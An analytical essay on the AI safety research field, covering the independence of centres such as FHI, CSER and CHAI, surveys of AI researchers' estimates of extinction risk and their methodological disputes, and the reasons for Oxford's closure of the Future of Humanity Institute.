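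*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures how closed the field is by analysing who writes with whom across more than 6,000 papers. Researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias, mostly write with people from their own side, and few authors connect the two. The analysis covers only repeat contributors. It leaves out everyone who contributed to just one paper, nearly four-fifths of the authors, because their numbers would have distorted the results.

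*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten the true share could be as high as 28%. Even then, most alignment papers would cite no outside check of their main result.

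### Do all new fields start like this?

Defenders of the centres can answer that new fields usually begin with a few people who know one another and a few patrons willing to pay them. MIRI's Nate Soares made the historical part of this argument when he explained the institute's secrecy. He cited Michael Faraday, who spent years exploring electricity and magnetism with an intuition he could not put into equations, and James Clerk Maxwell, who later read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few lines. Soares concluded that small communities regularly clear up a subject before everyone else understands it.

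On Overthink, Ahmed cites the mathematician John McCarthy, who said he came up with the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Ahmed takes this as evidence that AI has involved hype from the beginning. But it is also another precedent for a field starting with a small group, a catchy name and a single patron and still producing real science. Insularity is a problem in the rest of AI research too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports that these papers are more insular.

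This is a good explanation of why the ties existed. Russell could hardly have waited for a neutral donor. But the history also shows that a small group later needs outsiders to test its ideas and written work that others can build on. Physicists had reason to trust Maxwell's equations after Heinrich Hertz, working in Germany, produced the radio waves they predicted, and Maxwell could build on Faraday only because he could read what Faraday had written. MIRI's examples are also all successes, whereas cold fusion had a small community of researchers who likewise thought they understood something everyone else had missed.

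### How independent was each centre?

Researchers can know one another and still be independent. One researcher's agreement with another is useful evidence if they could have reached a different answer and would have said so. That is more likely when they came to the problem by another route, have a job that does not depend on agreeing, and submit their work to referees with no stake in it. A large number of AI safety papers does not show independent agreement about extinction, because *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature, found that the field covers many other risks. For example, work that makes an image classifier more reliable is safety research, but it is not evidence for claims about superintelligence.

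FHI was the least independent of the three. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from the same mailing lists and had discussed each other's work since the early 2000s, so they did not reach their shared views independently. Oxford's hiring panels and the European Research Council provided outside scrutiny, but they mostly assessed FHI's competence rather than whether it was right about AI. After 2017 it depended heavily on a foundation that also supported MIRI. But FHI also included people who rejected parts of the usual account of AI risk, such as Hanson and, later, Eric Drexler.

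CSER was more independent of MIRI and LessWrong on some risks than on others. Rees's fears about biotechnology did not come from LessWrong, and neither did the work of Cambridge's climate and biodiversity researchers. Beard and Torres describe a newer approach to existential risk, developed partly inside some of the research centres, that studies how global systems fail and focuses less on ethics. Beard works at CSER, however, and is partly describing colleagues. On AI, the centre began with Tallinn's worry, which came from Yudkowsky, and with an administrator from FHI. Sandberg calls CSER and FHI "sibling institutes", and their work on AI had much the same origins.

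Of the university centres, CHAI came closest to being independent of MIRI and LessWrong. Russell had been working on how machines could infer people's goals since the late 1990s, before LessWrong existed, and he and the other founding professors held posts that did not depend on the centre. Referees at the main AI conferences reviewed its papers. CHAI and MIRI shared a donor, but MIRI also paid for Carey's criticism of CHAI's off-switch theorem. Russell's support is therefore good evidence that giving machines the right goals is a real technical problem, but much weaker evidence for MIRI's forecast that nobody will solve it in time.

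## Do surveys show that AI researchers take extinction seriously?

In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, most put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or a similarly bad outcome, at 5% or more. When another team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Many specialists outside the founding circle regard extinction as a real possibility, but few treat it as their main concern.

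### Early polls among friends

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, decades before Oxford had an institute on the subject. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll as a forerunner of their own.

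FHI ran its first poll at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and a 1% chance that all nuclear wars together would. Participants gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing a million people, a 5% chance of killing a billion and a 0.05% chance of killing everyone. For superintelligent AI the figures were 10%, 5% and 5%, which suggests they thought that AI, unlike a pandemic, would probably kill everyone if it killed a billion people.

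Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people answered, and they left out blank replies, some of which may have meant zero. In any case, people who attend a conference on catastrophes are a poor guide to what AI researchers think. FHI's next poll, at its January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, has the same weakness. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) is based on 35 forms, from about 41% of participants. Many respondents gave a high probability both to extremely good and to extremely bad consequences. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this was an informal poll of "an already self-selected group".

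Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

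| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
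| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% mostly reflects the conference audiences, who supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. The other 55 replies came from the two groups of established AI researchers, whose averages were much lower. Even 8% is a high probability for the end of humanity, but it is an average of 29 people's answers, so a few very worried respondents could have raised it.

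In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents shared his view, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by personal email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers could hardly have shown it, and Müller and Bostrom compared them with the earlier answers only on when machines would reach human level.

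### Etzioni asks about dates

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he polled 193 senior researchers who had been made fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked only one question, which was when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

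Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred that people who gave such dates were not worried. By the same reasoning, someone who expects the worst effects of climate change after 2050 must think it harmless. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll.

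Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's inference but generous to Bostrom's poll. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure includes outcomes that are only bad on balance, and it comes from the same 29 people. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would settle the remaining disagreements. His poll did usefully show that a quarter of these senior researchers thought superintelligence would never come, an opinion they could not express in a questionnaire that required them to assume it would.

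### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published machine-learning researchers instead of conference audiences. Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran its first survey in 2016 with Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 people (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly and a 20% chance that it would turn out extremely well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and 12% wanted less.

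Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, when 738 people answered (17%), and again in October 2023, when it wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported both rounds in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI researchers read and referee the journal, so publication there gave the survey an editorial standing that the early arguments for AI catastrophe never had, although the referees were assessing the survey and not the danger itself.

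In 2023 every respondent got a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run outcomes, but with a stricter definition of machine intelligence, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The most pessimistic option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions, picked at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about future AI advances in general, one was about people's inability to control AI, and one was about AI advances within the next 100 years.

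| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Most of the same researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Opinions also varied widely. The average answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

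Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. When the 2023 results appeared in the journal, AI Impacts said in the *FAQ* on its methods that the new ones would be out soon. More than a year later, researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, compared 241 language models' answers to the general extinction question with those of the 1,321 researchers.

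### Three per cent at University College London

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) objected in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, as in surveys like these, hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In the summer of 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 researchers whose papers on AI had been posted online since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

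O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype came to 5.1%, alignment and control to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%. They called the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Each answer could go into as many as three, and several categories cover worries close to existential risk. The team filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready" under safety (1.6%), the eventual disempowerment of humans under disempowerment (1.0%), and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems under advanced AI (2.0%). Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%, which is an upper limit because it counts some answers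 twice and includes vague ones. So between 3% and 12% of researchers named the kind of worry that FHI and CHAI were set up to study or came to study.

### Why both results can be true

Grace's team asked researchers how likely extinction was, while O'Donovan's team asked what worried them most. Suppose 100 researchers each think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding the world with misinformation. Grace's team would report a median of 5%, and O'Donovan's team would find that nobody named existential risk. The UCL figure therefore doesn't mean that 97% of researchers dismiss extinction.

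AI Impacts' own survey found a broadly similar order of worries among researchers. Grace's team also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The rest of the top five were the manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control and inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked outside the top five.

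A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anybody expects from misinformation. A person who believed that figure and ranked worries by expected harm would put extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't, and there are at least two explanations. One is that people seldom rank their worries this way. For example, many smokers accept that cigarettes may kill them but worry more about the rent. The other is that some researchers who write "5%" may not mean it as a considered estimate that should affect what they do.

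Other answers from 2023 suggest that researchers are not very worried by the estimates they give. Grace's team summarised Russell's warning that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% of respondents thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. When the team asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said almost entirely or to a large extent, though they may have had the general public in mind. Still, many researchers seem to think that the risk is real but that most talk about it is confused.

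O'Donovan and colleagues also infer too much from their result. They take it to show that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but a researcher can expect very powerful machines and still worry most about the people who will use them. Among their respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the team didn't define the term and some may have had something modest in mind.

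### The disputed response rate

Each team has criticised the other's survey. AI Impacts says that only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded, against 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct. The 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, and the 4% on the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed after dropping unfinished questionnaires and those from people who had not ticked the consent form.

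A fair comparison has to use the same stage of both surveys, and divide by the same thing. AI Impacts' 15% leaves out 1,607 addresses that did not work, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many of their emails bounced. Dividing by all the emails each team sent gives:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
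| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did better at every stage, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. Bounced emails can't explain much of this. If 8% of UCL's messages bounced, as AI Impacts' did, excluding them would raise UCL's 7.6% only to 8.3%. Money probably explains more, since AI Impacts offered each participant $50 and UCL offered nothing. In a trial before the main 2023 survey, Grace's team found that people offered the reward were substantially more likely to take part.

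Neither response rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and from which they expected only about 10% for an invitation list as long as theirs. Even so, about six in seven of the people AI Impacts could reach, and more than nine in ten of those UCL wrote to, are missing from the results.

### Who stayed away

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. This is called non-response bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, gave an example of how it could happen. He opened the 2023 survey, decided that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and declined to take part. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

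Among other precautions, Grace's team described the subject in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though the invitation named the team and linked to earlier surveys. Only about 15% of the people who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. Few people can therefore have quit when they reached the questions about extinction, as Dietterich did.

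The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed in *Scientific American* that senior people would be too busy to reply. Their lower response rate seems to have made little difference to the results, since 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience made more difference, as the share was 48% among those with 20 years or more in their field.

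AI Impacts' best evidence comes from people who had hardly considered the subject. Grace's team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave extinction a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole group, while those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to publicise it, so the 5% did not come from campaigners. Campaigners would also have given a higher figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

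This does not deal with the opposite problem, of sceptics who find the whole exercise silly and delete the email. AI Impacts thinks it would take massive bias to overturn its findings. That depends on the finding. Suppose that 15% of researchers answer and 58% of them give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among all researchers would fall to a half if it were just under 49% among those who did not answer:

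0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48.6% ≈ 50%

A gap of nine or ten percentage points is quite possible, so it remains uncertain whether the typical AI researcher gives 5%. The claim that a substantial minority is worried is much safer. Among respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. For the share among all researchers to be as low as 10%, only about 5% of those who didn't respond could hold that view. Neither side has found evidence of a gap that large between respondents and non-respondents.

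O'Donovan and colleagues have weaker evidence that their respondents are representative. They accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers, but they report no comparison with those who did not respond. Their main result is still fairly robust. Even if non-respondents were three times as likely as respondents to name existential risk as their top worry, only about one in ten would do so.

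### The wording and the sponsors

Dietterich's more general complaint was that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, so almost any answer could sound alarming. This is a fair objection to the question about long-run outcomes, but not to the three extinction questions, which contain no such assumption. A researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered zero, and the medians were still 5% or 10%.

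However, small changes of wording did affect the answers. A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than all kinds combined, yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. The questions were assigned at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to be the cause. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The effect is smaller than it appears from the medians, because people like round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In one group 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, and in the other 51% did.

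Other teams that worded the question differently got a wider range of results. In a 2019 survey led by Zhang, 524 authors from the same two machine-learning conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022 another group asked researchers who work on language whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Grace and colleagues describe their findings as broadly in line with such surveys, but add that the surveys differ substantially from one another.

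Some critics suspect that the sponsors influenced the wording. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the acknowledgements list Jaan Tallinn, Nick Beckstead and Shahar Avin, all part of the network around the university centres. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, told *Scientific American* that people were starting to question whether the movement should set the agenda. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because money for such work is easy to find, and that she spent about $100,000 on payments meant to reduce bias. She has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

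Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the answers, and Grace's team has put the anonymised data online, where critics can check them. The sponsors' interests matter more in the choice of subject, because people who worry about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it, and the answers then become headlines. The UCL team had views of its own too, and its question was unlikely to make extinction look important. Both teams asked reasonable questions and got answers they could use. Mitchell also noted that AI Impacts had not written to researchers who published at the main AI ethics conferences, who would probably have put present harms first.

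### Does 5% mean one in twenty?

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities, so a researcher who thinks extinction extremely unlikely might still answer with a small whole-number percentage. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered with a percentage. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, an estimate of 5% would become about 1 in 20 million.

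AI Impacts replies that a person who wants to express a tiny probability in whole numbers would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or much more, and it is hard to believe they all meant a tiny probability. Those who had thought hardest about the subject, and so had the most practice with unlikely events, gave higher figures. Nobody seems to have replicated the effect.

This is persuasive against the idea that researchers were merely rounding up, but less so against the idea that a question's format influences the answer. People asked for a percentage choose from a scale on which 5% already looks low, and all four of AI Impacts' questions used that scale. Grace and colleagues concede in the journal that their respondents might be open to a similar effect, though perhaps less than the general public. They could easily test this by giving a random half of the next sample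 the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. They already use this method to test how wording affects researchers' predicted dates.

It is also unclear what the 5% refers to, because the questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace thinks many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind, since some wrote about dangers other than extinction. Newspaper reports of a 5% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" therefore claim more than the researchers said.

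### Researchers as forecasters

Experts in many subjects have done poorly at long-range prediction, and AI researchers contradict themselves about dates. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Their date for tasks also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

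Specialists also disagree about what AI will achieve. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. People who differ that much about a well-defined task are unlikely to be precise about something as vague as extinction or severe disempowerment.

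Skilled forecasters give much lower numbers. In 2022 Karger's team also asked 88 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 0.38%, against 3% for specialists in AI and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, though. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so there is no neutral way to decide which group is right.

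An average of many rough guesses can be quite accurate, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, if people's mistakes are independent and so cancel out. Researchers who have read the same articles and seen the same films may all be wrong in the same direction, and a bigger sample would not help. Respondents could say that they had hardly thought about AI's effects, or that they could not remember thinking about them at all. The finding about this group is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that much of the 5% comes from people with no worked-out view.

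### What the numbers are good for

Grace's strongest defence of her surveys is that they correct a mistake. She says people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. The surveys show that this has been false since at least 2016. Passengers would want to know if even a third of an airline's engineers thought its planes had a one in ten chance of crashing, even if those estimates were crude. Similarly, Grace's defence doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate, so it doesn't matter much whether the median is 2% or 10%.

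The subject has limited expert standing, because at least a large minority of AI researchers regards it as a serious question. The surveys can't show how it gained that standing. The median was already 5% in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* and in the year CHAI opened, and there is no earlier survey of the same population to compare it with. Michie's poll suggests that some computer scientists had been uneasy all along.

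The surveys are weak evidence about the risk itself because they record researchers' conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Dietterich doubts that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to defend their figures. An answer of 5% counts the same towards the median whether the researcher worked through Bostrom's argument and found a flaw in it, was thinking of engineered viruses, or picked a number that sounded prudent.

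## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute, and where did the work go?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. FHI had been unable to hire freely or raise money since 2020, and many of its researchers had already left. Oxford has never given a detailed reason. Former staff mostly blame the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, but some also blame the way FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, ran the institute. Many of them now do similar research at nonprofits and AI companies, where they don't need faculty approval or have to publish in journals.

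### From the freeze to the closure

In 2019, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed threats to the institute's survival and voted on them, according to Ough's book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Many suggestions were about the administration, and some mentioned a hiring freeze. A freeze on both hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. FHI attributes it to the philosophy faculty in its closing statement, but Ough writes that the university imposed it.

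FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception, but it kept losing people. Allan Dafoe's governance team, the largest in the institute, left Oxford in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions", as Sandberg puts it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scheme for young researchers, resigned that August. By June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh left, FHI had no more staff than in 2017. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

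In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. He returned in August. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer.

Lack of money did not close the institute, which left much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant unspent.

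### What Oxford has said

A university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution, the student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

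Neither statement gives a reason. The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether his email had anything to do with the decision, and says the answer was no. Oxford has not contradicted him. The lack of bandwidth is a plausible explanation, because FHI had grown larger than the faculty meant to administer it. But it doesn't explain why Oxford closed the institute instead of moving it or paying for more administrators. The university also hasn't explained why the freeze began or who made the final decision. The pandemic, which led many universities to stop hiring in 2020, would hardly explain a freeze that lasted more than three years.

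### Paperwork and politics

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about 15 hours.

The delays sometimes affected research. During the first wave of Covid-19, FHI's researchers ran a forecasting website that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to produce forecasts for the whole world and warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. The university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because FHI would have spent it on outside software engineers.

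Bostrom thinks the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later, while FHI kept changing what it studied. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

The faculty had its own complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. These are small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Earlier quarrels may therefore have caused some of the 308 emails.

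Sandberg concedes part of this, saying that FHI several times made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. It also kept the informal structure of a small group for too long as it grew. According to staff, the university reacted badly when FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy.

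Cotton-Barratt made similar criticisms in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom as a thinker but said he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. He sent the letter to colleagues and some of the institute's allies, and somebody passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

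Friction with the faculty is the best-supported explanation for FHI's decline, because former staff agree that it was severe even though they disagree about who was at fault. However, nearly all the evidence comes from FHI's side, and the faculty's account might make the restrictions look more reasonable.

### Bostrom's email and effective altruism

Bostrom was 23 when he sent the email to the extropians' mailing list, during a discussion of offensive ways of putting things. He claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked stating it bluntly, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. He says he apologised within a day.

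The philosopher Émile Torres found the email decades later. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but had become one of its fiercest critics. When Bostrom heard that Torres was about to publish the email, he released it himself with a new apology. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but added that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology, and Torres cited the affair as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. The university concluded that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

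The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email came to light, but it may have hastened FHI's closure. During his suspension Bostrom was not allowed to contact his colleagues, and staff say the university refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone but its director. FHI therefore lost several months in which it might have negotiated, shortly before the faculty decided about the contracts.

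Effective altruism had also become a liability. In 2021 FHI moved into an office building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2022 some of its staff travelled repeatedly to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away large sums. His cryptocurrency business collapsed that autumn, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. A former employee of the centre told Ough that Oxford had "a weird beef" with the movement.

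Other evidence suggests that Oxford did not object to the movement's money or to its interest in AI. In March 2025, less than a year after the closure, FHI's biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of £4.25 million over four years for research on technical AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The same school had first housed FHI.

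### The wrong faculty?

FHI's senior staff looked for an alternative to the philosophy faculty. They talked to the physics faculty about moving there, and considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. They also considered hiring a chief executive to manage the institute so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and some suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, though they offered Ough no proof.

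The philosophy faculty may also have doubted the quality of the research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce danger, instead of treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks. She doesn't speak for the faculty, whose opinion of the work is unknown.

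Oxford doesn't seem to have closed the institute because of its subject. Within four months, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI's future. Ough notes that the lab had entirely new staff and paid much more respect to classical philosophy.

At a farewell gathering in a pub, Toby Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The order of events supports his view. Disputes over administration had already weakened the institute, and by the time the scandals came, it had few people left and few supporters in the faculty.

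### The Global Priorities Institute

As late as November 2024, there was good reason to think FHI could have survived by behaving more like an ordinary academic institute. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) belonged to the same faculty and also studied the long-term future, but Ough called it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". GPI had opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

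GPI's researchers published in journals that philosophers and economists respect, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. The young economists it trained went on to places such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. Some of its staff wrote about the danger from AI. Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, and David Thorstad argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

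The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It gives no reason on its website. Its donors may have stopped funding it, its leaders may have wanted to do something else, or it too may have fallen out with the university. Its closure weakens the comparison with FHI. GPI had avoided most of FHI's mistakes, and its conventional publications may have made life in the faculty easier, but it still outlasted FHI by less than 16 months.

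### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The governance team that left FHI in 2021 became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, which is about as many as FHI had at its peak. GovAI spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as the year before, and moved its main office from Oxford to London. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships, and it accepted fewer than one in 200. FHI could not have grown like this while it needed a faculty's permission to hire.

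GovAI depends more on its donors than on universities. Its funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had both also funded AI Impacts' surveys.

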